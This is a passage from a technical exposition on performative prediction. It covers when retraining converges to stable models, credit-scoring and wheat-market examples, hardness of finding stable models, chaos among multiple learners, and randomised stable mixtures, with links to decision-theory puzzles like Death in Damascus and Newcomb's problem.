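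A bank can work out β and γ from its loss function and the range of its data, but it has to learn ε from its borrowers. Rescaling the parameters does not help, because the resulting changes in ε and β/γ cancel, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). A penalty on large parameters can help by raising γ, but the bank then reaches a model that is stable for the penalised loss, not necessarily for the original one.

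For gradient descent with very small steps, the 2020 convergence proof required ε to be below γ/(β + γ), which is half the threshold for full retraining when β = γ. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether this stricter condition was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it was not, because gradient descent with a suitable step size converges whenever ρ is below 1, provided the stable model is not at the edge of the allowed range.

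### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested both procedures on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset, each described by ten features, and 45% of these borrowers had defaulted. The bank predicts default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. They want a low score, but a change of size c carries a penalty of c²/(2ε). An applicant does best by changing these features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the vector of the bank's weights on them. A larger ε makes the penalty smaller, and ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. The changes do not affect whether anyone repays.

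Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Gradient descent behaved similarly but took longer. In a version with only two features, the stable model for a small ε was close to the optimal one, while a large ε made the models oscillate.

Retraining converged in the simulation under much weaker conditions than the theory's guarantees require. Only the run with ε = 0.01 met the condition for full retraining. No run met the 2020 condition for gradient descent, but gradient descent still converged for small ε. The simulation is weaker evidence about real banks, because its applicants know the model's exact weights and respond by formula. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that most experiments in the field likewise add an invented response to an existing dataset.

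### When to deploy

So far we have assumed that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment, but a real bank sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining on samples gets close to the stable model if ρ is below 1/2, but the sample size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample size by about 2,000.

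Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this by studying updates made one case at a time. The bank adjusts its model's parameters after each borrower and decides when to put the adjusted model into use. Under *greedy deployment*, it deploys the model after every adjustment. Under *lazy deployment*, it makes many adjustments using data collected under one deployed model before replacing that model.

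Both methods converge if ρ is below 1. Greedy deployment behaves like ordinary training with γ replaced by γ − εβ, so it converges more slowly as ρ approaches 1. Lazy deployment comes close to full retraining if it collects enough data between deployments, because its adjustments then nearly reach the best fit.

The choice between greedy and lazy deployment depends partly on how much each deployment costs. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs 10,000 borrowers and 10,000 deployments to reach an average squared error of 1/10,000. Lazy deployment needs only about 100 deployments if the number of borrowers between deployments grows with the square of the round number, but it uses roughly a million borrowers.

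In the credit simulator, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100, which is about 10,000 times the threshold in the theorem. The stable model used for comparison came from retraining until the model stopped changing, so full retraining must have converged at ε = 100 too.

### Environments with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for memory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the new distribution as a function of the model and the previous distribution. In one example, some groups of applicants hear about a new lending model immediately, while others still respond to an older one. In another, only a fraction of the population responds in each round.

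The goal is now a stable pair: a distribution that persists while the model is in use, and a model that fits that distribution best. Here ε limits the effect of a change in the model and also the effect of a change in the previous distribution. Retraining converges if

ε < 1/(1 + β/γ).

This is stricter than ε < γ/β because effects accumulate. If the bank keeps one model in use, a shift of ε in the first round causes a further shift of up to ε² in the second, and so on, for a total of up to ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this total in the condition ρ < 1 gives the new threshold.

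Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference with an outcome equal to 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the forecaster always predicts the last outcome. Without the memory term εy, forecasts approach 2.5. With that term, each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the last, so forecasts that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep growing without limit.

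Memory can also help retraining converge. In the third wheat market, where refitting diverged, suppose that each year after the first, a random half of the farmers respond to the new forecast and the rest plant as before. If the first forecast is 3 and everyone responds to it, the first three prices are 5.5, 3.63 and 4.09. They approach the correct value of 4 because the farmers who plant as before make the swings smaller.

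A developer might wait for the data to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges, but their upper bound on the number of deployment rounds is higher than for retraining every round. When groups respond with different delays, the two methods take a similar number of rounds, and waiting requires fewer retrainings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* allows the data to depend on the whole history of models, but its guarantees apply to mixtures of models.

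### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. So the network has more than one best fit, which strong convexity rules out.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by measuring the distance between models by their predictions, which are usually what people respond to. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in the parameters. They replace the old conditions with four new ones:

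1. The χ² divergence between the data from two models is at most ε times the average squared difference between their predictions. This divergence averages the squared relative differences in how likely each case is.
2. The average squared difference between two models' predictions is at most C times as large on the original data as on the data that any model produces.
3. The loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with constant γ.
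4. The slope of the loss in the prediction is never steeper than M.

Retraining then contracts by the factor √(Cε)M/γ, provided that every weighted average of two prediction functions in the model class is also in the class. This is usually not true of a network of fixed size. For squared loss, Mofakhami and colleagues prove that the network still ends up near a stable model if the factor is below 1/2, and that it gets closer the better it can approximate the best predictions.

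The first condition is restrictive because the χ² divergence is infinite if one model produces cases that never occur under the other. It rules out the 2020 credit simulation, where different model weights move the same borrowers to different points.

Mofakhami and colleagues therefore simulated a different response. The bank rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant swaps their changeable features for those of a random other person. Theory guarantees that a network ends up near a stable model if δ is above about 0.67. A small network did converge at 0.7 and 0.9, the two tested values in that range. But the guarantee covers neural networks only when their predictions make a limited difference. With δ at 0.7, each applicant has at least a 70% chance of rejection, so the network can change that chance by at most 30 percentage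 points.

Other researchers keep the parameters and accept a weaker result. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Li and Wai on non-convex losses, in which training reaches a model whose average gradient is close to zero on the data that result from deploying it. That model may not be the best fit to those data.

### Learning from older data

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) improves the neural-network result by averaging the difference in predictions over the data that a deployed model produces, instead of over the original data. This removes C from the factor and leaves √ε·M/γ. The paper also proves that neither this rate nor the 2020 rate can be improved without further assumptions, because retraining converges no faster on some problems.

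Those limits apply to developers who train only on the latest data. Khorsandi and colleagues also consider training on a weighted mix of data from several past deployments. When the last two deployments have equal weight and C is close to 1, they prove convergence for √ε·M/γ up to about 1.155 instead of 1. Averaging over more rounds did not improve their guarantee.

Older data can help in the second wheat market, where refitting alternated between 0 and 10. If the forecaster averages the last two prices instead, the forecasts after 0 and 10 are 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.63 and 4.06, and they converge to the correct value of 5. Averaging works here because successive errors from refitting have opposite signs. It would not work in a market where the price rose by more than the forecast did, because the errors would all have the same sign.

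### From a sample to a population

A bank might try out a model on some of its customers, retrain it as they respond, and then use it for everyone. The model has changed the trial customers, so they are no longer typical. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse such a model can do on the original population than the best available model.

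Suppose the trial has n customers, at most m of whom change in any round. Part of the bound comes from sampling error and shrinks as n grows. Another part grows with the share m/n, so a larger trial doesn't remove it if the same share of customers responds. This part also depends on ε(1 + L), where L is how far the best fit moves per unit shift in the data. The bound stays limited however often the bank retrains if ε(1 + L) is below 1, but grows exponentially if it is above 1. Step 3 of the contraction proof implies that L is at most β/γ, which gives the same threshold as for environments with memory.

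The bounds are tightest for the first model, which the bank fitted before anyone responded. Rodemann and colleagues still see a use for the later data, which help the bank estimate how many people in the wider population will respond. In the worst case, the trial customers act as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until the bank releases it fully.

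One example applies the bounds to German employment records. In it, a hypothetical job centre offers training to people a model predicts will stay unemployed. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's average loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this bound, and the changed records account for the rest.

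This guarantee is loose, because the loss is logarithmic and predicting a 50% chance for every person would give a loss of only 0.69. The calculation also treats every changed record as a response to the model, although some people's circumstances would have changed anyway.

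## Oscillation, missing stable points and computational hardness

Retraining may jump back and forth past a stable model without reaching it when the conditions of the convergence theorem don't hold. In other problems, no stable model exists, or one exists but no practical method can find it. A developer needs to know which problem has occurred, because smaller training steps can stop an oscillation but cannot create a stable model if none exists.

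### When retraining jumps past a stable model

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. Deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ, and the loss is βyθ. The loss of θ′ on the data that θ produces is therefore

DPR(θ, θ′) = εβθθ′.

If θ is 0, every model has zero loss on the resulting data, so 0 is stable. If θ is positive, a lower θ′ always gives a lower loss, so the best fit is −1. On the data from −1, the best fit is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at exactly 0.

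A smaller ε shrinks the differences between the models' losses but does not change which model has the lowest loss, so it does not help. The loss is linear in θ′, so γ is zero and the convergence theorem does not apply.

The performative risk is εβθ², so the stable model is also optimal, and the two models that retraining alternates between are the worst. At each retraining, the developer expects the new model to have a loss of −εβ, but its loss is εβ once it is in use.

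Either of two changes to the training would fix this. The first is to use gradient descent with step size η, which multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ each round, so θ converges to 0 if the steps are small. The second is to add a penalty of γθ²/2 to the loss, which makes the best fit −(εβ/γ)θ. With ε = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.2, successive models are then 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. For smooth convex losses in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty brings the performative risk within a constant times √ε/(1 − ε) of the minimum, if ε is below 1 and no two models are more than 1 apart.

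Strong convexity is not enough if the slope of the loss can jump. In another of their examples, y is again εθ and the loss is

C × max(−1, yθ) + γ(θ − 1)²/2,

where C is very large. The best fit must first bring yθ down to −1, and then be as close to 1 as possible. If ε is 0.1 and the deployed model is 2, y is 0.2 and the best fit is −5. Then y is −0.5 and the best fit is 2 again. A stable model lies between them, at γ/(γ + Cε), but retraining never finds it. A smaller ε makes the swings wider.

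### When no stable model exists

Now let θ be a forecast between 0 and 1, scored by squared error. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower, much like the bridge that drivers avoid when they expect it to be busy. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees an outcome of 1, so she forecasts 1 and sees an outcome of 0. Her forecasts alternate as in the linear example, but here no stable model exists, because the best fit is always 0 or 1 and neither fits the data it produces.

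The performative risk is (1 − θ)² for forecasts below 1/2 and θ² for the rest. Its minimum is 1/4, at θ = 1/2, whereas retraining has a loss of 1 in every round. The optimal forecast is not stable, because it always leads to an outcome of 0, and a forecast of 0 would have had no loss on those data.

For the two forecasts that retraining uses, the decoupled risks are:

| | Loss of forecasting 0 | Loss of forecasting 1 |
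|---|---|---|
| Data from forecasting 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data from forecasting 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same table describes Death in Damascus when the man cannot randomize. The two forecasts correspond to the two cities, and death counts as a loss of 1. The row is the city where Death expects the man, and the column is the city the man goes to. Neither forecast is stable, just as neither city is ratifiable.

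Unlike the man, who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, the forecaster can choose values between 0 and 1. These intermediate forecasts can lower her loss, but they are not stable either, because the outcome depends only on which side of 1/2 they fall. With small gradient steps, her forecast would stay close to 1/2 but never settle. Randomising helps her, as it helped the man.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that schools can cause a jump like this one when they help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

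### What guarantees a stable model

The existence theorem mentioned earlier assumes a bounded, convex set of models, a convex loss, and data that change continuously with the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove it in four steps.

1. For each deployed model θ, take all the models that best fit its data. There is at least one, because a continuous loss has a minimum on a closed and bounded set.
2. Since the loss is convex, any average of two best fits is also a best fit. The set of best fits therefore has no gaps.
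3. The data change continuously with θ, so if a sequence of deployed models approaches θ and their best fits approach some model, that model is a best fit for θ.
4. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions that return a set of points. It implies that some θ is among its own best fits, which makes it stable.

The threshold example fails at step 3. Suppose we remove the jump by letting the outcome fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Continuity guarantees that a stable model exists, and here it is a forecast of 1/2, which is exactly right. But retraining isn't guaranteed to reach it. The sensitivity is 50, and a forecaster who starts at 0.501 will go to 0.45, then 1, then 0, then 1 again.

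An upper limit on forecasts creates a stable forecast even in the earlier case where the outcome is always one more than the forecast. If the largest allowed forecast is 10, then 10 is stable, because it leads to an outcome of 11 and no other allowed forecast is closer to 11. It is still wrong by 1, like every other forecast.

Subtracting θ² from the loss in the linear example shows why convexity matters. On the data that deploying θ = 0 produces, both −1 and 1 now have a lower loss than 0, so 0 is no longer stable, and no other model is either.

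### Stable models that are hard to find

With one parameter and a continuous best fit, a developer can find a stable model by bisection. A stable model lies above the deployed model if the best fit is higher, and below it if the best fit is lower. Ten deployments narrow the search to about a thousandth of the range. With many parameters, "above" and "below" no longer split the possibilities in two, and the search can become very hard.

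Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The class PPAD contains certain problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. In one such problem, a large triangle is divided into small ones, and every corner point is red, blue or green. The large triangle's three corners have different colours, and the points along each of its sides use only the colours of that side's two ends. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours, and the problem is to find one.

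In the proof, each small triangle is a room, and each edge with one red end and one blue end is a door. A room with all three colours has one door, and any other room has two or none. Someone who enters from outside and keeps walking through new doors ends up either in a three-coloured room or back outside. The number of outside doors is odd, and each walk that ends outside uses two of them, so at least one walk ends in a three-coloured room.

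If each outer side has 2¹⁰⁰ points and a program gives the colour of any point, the walk may be too long to complete. PPAD is the class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by this kind of argument. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria in two-player games.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1. They call a model δ-stable if switching to any other model would reduce the loss on the original model's data by at most δ, as estimated from the slope of the loss at the original model. For a convex loss, the actual reduction is no larger than this estimate.

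Their hard cases have a simple form. Each parameter lies between 0 and 1, the loss is half the squared distance between θ and z, and z is an affine function of θ (a matrix times θ plus a constant). Finding a δ-stable model is hard even if ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is 1.0068 for δ = 0.0001.

If the parameters could take any value, the developer would only have to solve a set of linear equations. Limiting each parameter to between 0 and 1 makes the problem hard, because she must work out which parameters end up at 0, which at 1 and which in between. For 100 parameters, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for other bounded convex sets, such as a ball, but that proof applies only when the solution must be extremely accurate.

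### How a fixed-point problem becomes a retraining problem

Suppose we want to find a fixed point of a function T that maps a set of parameters into itself. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a retraining problem as follows.

1. Let the loss be ‖θ‖²/2 − θ·z, where θ·z is the sum of the products of matching entries. The best fit to a single case z is θ = z.
2. Let every case that follows the deployment of θ be T(θ). Retraining then replaces θ with T(θ), so the stable models are the fixed points of T.
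3. For this loss, β and γ are both 1, so ρ is the largest factor by which T stretches the distance between two points. Call this factor K.
4. To bring ρ close to 1, replace T(θ) with g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where λ is small. The fixed points are the same, but ρ is now at most 1 + λK.

Step 4 makes it harder to tell whether a model is nearly stable, because the distance from θ to g(θ) is only λ times the distance from θ to T(θ). The developer therefore needs a more accurate answer, which is why the hardness threshold depends on δ. Random variation in the data makes no difference as long as the data's mean is g(θ).

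The table combines these results with earlier ones that Anagnostides and colleagues cite.

| ρ | Finding a δ-stable model |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but slowly if ρ is close to 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but other methods are efficient |
| Above 1 by a small multiple of δ⁴ | Time grows as a power of log(1/δ) |
| Above 1 by a small multiple of δ | Time grows as a power of 1/δ |
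| Above 1 by 68δ or more | PPAD-hard |

When ρ is exactly 1, retraining may overshoot, but the direction it moves the model still shows which side the stable models are on. A search can therefore rule out part of the space after each retraining.

PPAD-hardness applies even if the developer knows the formula for the distribution map. A bank usually doesn't, and may have to learn about its borrowers by deploying models and refitting them. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any method that learns only this way needs, in the worst case, a number of refits exponential in the number of parameters, even with ρ just above 1. Faster computers would not reduce that number. The bound would hold even if PPAD problems could be solved efficiently, which the paper considers unlikely but does not rule out.

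All of these are worst-case results, and a particular bank's problem may be much easier, as it was in the credit simulator.

Ratifiable policies can be just as hard to find. In a game against a copy of oneself, a ratifiable policy is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Any two-player game can be rewritten in this form, so an efficient way to find ratifiable policies would also find Nash equilibria in general.

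### Optimal classifiers for applicants who adapt

Optimal models can be hard to find too. In strategic classification, a bank publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and the applicants change their features if acceptance is worth the effort. Hardt and co-authors proved in 2016 that finding the most accurate rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method for finding it would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems efficiently.

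A bank might settle for a local optimum, a rule that it cannot improve by changing the decision for just one type of applicant. It could find one by repeatedly making any such change that improves accuracy, until none is left. The search must end because there are finitely many rules, but it may take exponentially many steps. PLS is the class of problems that this kind of search eventually solves, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a locally optimal rule is PLS-hard.

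The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that moving any single point would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each point becomes an unqualified applicant, and each link becomes a qualified applicant who can imitate the applicant at either end. If the bank accepts an unqualified applicant, it makes one mistake but also lets in the qualified applicants who can imitate that applicant. The proof sets the applicants' weights so that the change in accuracy is proportional to the change in the total weight of the links between the groups.

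Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a *stable* rule in this setting may be easier, but the question is open. They do prove PPAD-hardness for a version in which the bank also sets the cost of changing features, for instance through audits.

### Several learners and chaos

Oscillation can become chaotic when several learners predict the same outcome. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, use the example of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In their model, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, in proportion to that learner's influence. Each learner's forecast is a weighted average of the features. After each round, the learner shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its squared error.

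Under a mild condition on the features, there is exactly one stable set of models, and it also has the lowest total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some further conditions, the learners reach it if they adjust their weights slowly enough. But they also prove that, with two features and any fixed learning rate, the models behave chaotically once the learners' combined influence is large enough. There are then cycles of every length, and a large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again.

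In their simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. If all the learners start with the same weights, each round changes the weight p on that feature to

p / (p + (1 − p)exp(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + S),

where η is the learning rate and S is the learners' combined influence. Near 0.7, a round multiplies the error by about 1 − 0.21α, so the weights can settle there only if α is below about 9.5. Suppose η is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1. Eight learners can then settle at the stable weight, but nine can't. With 14 learners, a weight that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and the simulation showed no settling over 100 rounds.

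Reducing η to 0.01 would let these 14 learners converge. But Piliouras and Yu's theorem implies that at any fixed learning rate, adding enough learners of equal influence makes the system chaotic. A single learner with enough influence can have the same effect.

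## Randomising over models

A threshold can leave a developer with no stable model, and even when one exists, it may be too hard to find. Both problems concern single models, and in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid them by letting the developer choose at random among several. She draws a model, deploys it, and collects the resulting data.

A mixture μ is a probability distribution over models. It is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In symbols, for every rival θ′,

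average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, θ′), with θ drawn from μ on both sides.

In the grid of decoupled risks, a mixture gives each row a weight. The left-hand side is the weighted average of the diagonal entries, and the right-hand side is the average of the rival's column with the same weights. The mixture's stability gap is the largest amount, over all rivals, by which the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side. A stable model is a stable mixture with all its weight on one row.

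### The threshold problem again

In the threshold problem, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. An even mixture of the two has a loss of 1, because each forecast is always wrong. Half of the mixture's data are zeros and half are ones, so a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had a loss of only 1/4 on the same data, a gap of 3/4.

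An even mixture of 0.5 and 0.49 does much better. A forecast of 0.5 leads to outcome 0 and a loss of 0.25, and a forecast of 0.49 leads to outcome 1 and a loss of 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.2551. The data are again half zeros and half ones, so the best single forecast for them is still 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, and the mixture loses only about 0.005 more. Moving the lower forecast closer to 1/2 shrinks this gap but never closes it, because that forecast always loses slightly more than 1/4, and no other mixture is exactly stable here either.

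Randomising improves stability but not accuracy. The mixture produces balanced data, so the forecaster has almost no reason to retrain. The optimal forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 0.25, slightly less than the mixture's, but it is not stable.

### No-regret learning

The general result comes from online learning, the study of learners who choose a model in each round and then see a case. A learner's external regret after T rounds is

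Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − (the lowest value of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ) for any single θ).

A learner's regret over T cases is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same cases. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, even when an opponent picks each case after seeing the learner's model.

Suppose a developer uses a no-regret algorithm whose choices depend only on past data, the loss is bounded, and each zₜ comes from D(θₜ). Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture giving equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T is then stable to within Regret/T, on average over the random samples. The proof has four steps.

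1. Fix a rival θ′. The mixture's excess loss is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected loss of θₜ minus that of θ′, both on data from D(θₜ).
2. The developer sees one case per round, and ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′) is her estimate of that round's difference. She fixed θₜ before seeing zₜ, so the estimate is right on average, and the errors average out to zero.
3. The sum of these estimates is at most the regret, by definition.
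4. Dividing by T gives the bound.

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution map, so the map can be discontinuous and ρ can be large or undefined. No-regret algorithms can handle an opponent who reacts to each model, and a population that responds to predictions is one such opponent.

Ordinary retraining gets no help from the theorem in the threshold problem, because its regret there is about 3/4 per round. Refitting to all past data works much better. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss in the parameters, and W the greatest distance between two allowed models. The paper gives these bounds on the stability gap:

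| Method | Condition on the loss | Gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, steps shrinking like 1/√t | Convex | 3MW/(2√T) |
| Gradient descent, steps of 1/(γt) | Strongly convex | M²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
| Refitting to all past data | Strongly convex | M²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |

In the threshold problem, M and γ are both 2 and W is 1. The first bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 90,000 rounds, and the other two guarantee it after about 770.

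In this problem, the last two methods both forecast the average of the outcomes so far. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 goes to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. After 100 rounds, the mixture of all her forecasts has a gap of 0.018, compared with a bound of 0.056. Her forecasts gather around 1/2, the optimal forecast, so the mixture also becomes nearly optimal.

The guarantee covers the whole history of models, not the latest one by itself. If the forecaster stops after 101 rounds and keeps only her last forecast, 1/2, every outcome she sees from then on will be 0.

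### Fewer deployments

These methods deploy a new model for every case they learn from. In a September 2026 follow-up, Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore ask how few deployments are enough.

The paper first gives a short proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which a critic tries to name a rival that beats the developer's mixture. If the critic goes first, the developer can deploy the same rival, and the gap between their losses is zero. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play makes no difference. The developer can therefore choose her mixture first and still keep the gap as close to zero as she likes.

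The proof needs convexity. Suppose the outcome always equals the forecast θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so that forecasts far from the outcome score better. Every model then loses 1 on the data it produces. For any mixture of models, at least one of the constant forecasts 0 and 1 would have lost at least 1/4 less on the data the mixture produces.

For convex losses, the follow-up turns the existence proof into a method.

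1. Deploy a model near the centre of the set of rivals still under consideration, and collect a batch of data.
2. Estimate the average slope of the loss at that model. Rivals on the uphill side cannot do better on these data, so discard them.
3. Repeat until the remaining set is too small to contain a rival that would beat every deployed model, each on its own data, by more than the accuracy sought.
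4. Use the recorded slopes to calculate weights for the deployed models, so that no rival beats the weighted mixture by more than that accuracy. This step requires no new deployments.

With d parameters and a target accuracy of δ, the method needs about d log(1/δ) deployments. In the threshold problem, it amounts to bisection. The forecaster deploys 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and her tenth forecast is 1/2 − 1/1024. Putting equal weight on the first and tenth forecasts gives a gap of about 0.0005. Refitting to all past outcomes would take about 5,700 rounds to reach a gap that small.

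Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when δ is below roughly 1/d, no method can use substantially fewer deployments on every problem. A population could respond to each model by revealing the height and slope of some unknown convex function at that point. Finding a stable mixture would then mean finding the function's minimum, and a known theorem limits how quickly any method can do that.

### Replacing a mixture by its mean

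A bank might prefer to use one model instead of a mixture. If the mixture is stable, the bank could try averaging its models' parameters, but this can fail even when people respond weakly.

Suppose the outcome is two thirds of the forecast, the forecast lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Then ρ is 2/3, and the only stable model is 0. A mixture that forecasts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time leads to outcomes of 0 and 2/3, with an average loss of 1/24. The best single forecast for those data is 1/2, which has the same average loss, so the mixture is exactly stable. But the mixture's mean forecast, 3/4, is not stable, because it leads to an outcome of 1/2.

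The follow-up therefore uses a stricter test, which estimates a rival's saving from the slope of the loss at each deployed model. A mixture passes to within δ if, for every rival θ′,

average of S(θ)·(θ − θ′) ≤ δ,

where S(θ) is the average gradient at θ on data from D(θ). For a convex loss, this estimate is never less than the real saving. In the example, switching to 0 appears to save 1/4, so the mixture fails.

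Mixtures from the few-deployments method pass this test if each batch of data is large enough. If ρ is at most 1 and the smoothness and convexity conditions of the contraction theorem hold, the mean of any mixture that passes to within δ is a stable model to within δ. This includes ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle. The number of deployments the method needs also does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas the guaranteed convergence of retraining gets much slower. When ρ is above 1, the mean may not be stable. If it always were, the bank could efficiently solve PPAD-hard problems.

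### What the environment sees

The theorem assumes that people respond to the model drawn, not to the mixture. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of an education department that predicts which students will drop out. Each student responds to the prediction made about them, which comes from one model.

The result can change if people learn about the mixture and respond to it as a whole. Suppose that in the threshold problem they respond to the average forecast. The mixture of 0.5 and 0.49 has an average of 0.495, so the outcome is always 1. A constant forecast of 1 would then have no loss, so the gap rises from 0.005 to 0.255.

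The usual assumption in Death in Damascus is the reverse, that Death can predict which mixed strategy the man chooses but not how his coin will land. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, and Bell and colleagues both assume this. In the terms of this section, the policy of tossing a fair coin is a single stable model that contains a random element, not a mixture of models.

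If Death instead responded to the city drawn, as the population does in the theorem, the man would die every time. The coin toss would not be stable either. Death would be in each city half the time, and if that stayed fixed, a man who always went to Aleppo would survive half the time. Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion about deliberation: if Death can foresee where the man will go however the act is caused, no pure act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable.

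In the threshold problem, the outcome goes against the forecast just as reliably, but the forecaster can still find a nearly stable mixture because a forecast close to 1/2 has a loss of only about 1/4.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Stable mixtures are closely related to coarse correlated equilibria in game theory. In such an equilibrium, someone draws a joint plan for all the players at random, and each player must decide whether to follow it before learning what it is. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) defines the equilibrium by the condition that no player can gain by switching to one fixed strategy while the others follow the plan.

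We can see a stable mixture this way by treating the developer and the population as two players. Each joint plan pairs a model with the data it produces. If the population's only goal is to respond as the distribution map describes, it never gains by departing from the plan. The equilibrium then requires only that the developer not gain by departing either, which is the definition of a stable mixture. When the plan is always the same, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium and the mixture is a stable model.

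The equilibrium is "coarse" because the developer has to decide before the draw. If a forecaster using the mixture of 0.5 and 0.49 learned that she had drawn 0.5, she would know that the outcome would be 0, and would rather forecast 0. In Harper's version of Death in Damascus, by contrast, the man learns nothing about where Death is from seeing how his coin lands, so he has no reason to change his mind.

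This leniency helps explain why mixtures are easier to find than single stable models. Zhang and colleagues show that the slope test becomes PPAD-hard if the rival can be any function of the model drawn.

The theorem also extends to several learners who influence one another's data. If each uses a no-regret algorithm, the history of their joint choices is a stable mixture for all of them, however many there are, although the individual models may never converge. Earlier guarantees required the learners' squared ρ values to sum to less than 1, which rules out twelve learners with a ρ of 0.3 each.

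### Why a stable mixture can perform badly

To decide whether a mixture is stable, we score every rival on the mixture's data rather than on the data the rival would have produced. In the example where the outcome is two thirds of the forecast, the mixture of 0 and 1 loses 1/24. Always forecasting 0 would lose 1/6 on the mixture's data, so it looks worse, but it would lose nothing if the forecaster used it.

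Researchers in online learning noticed the same weakness in external regret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes an algorithm that has low regret but is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." The paper instead proposes using policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed a competitor from the start. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls this the natural benchmark for strategic, adaptive opponents.

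With a distribution map that has no memory, low policy regret means that the average performative risk is close to the optimum. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) remarks that policy regret seems the stronger notion, so one might expect an algorithm without it to have no external regret either. Newcomb's problem, with Bell and colleagues' payoffs, is a counterexample:

| Policy | Earnings per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
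|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Always take both | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A no-regret algorithm, like ordinary retraining, would therefore push a person who takes one box towards taking both.

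## Commitment against best response

A person who commits beforehand to taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem gives the predictor a reason to fill it. Game theorists have a standard way to analyse the advantage of committing first.

### A game with a leader

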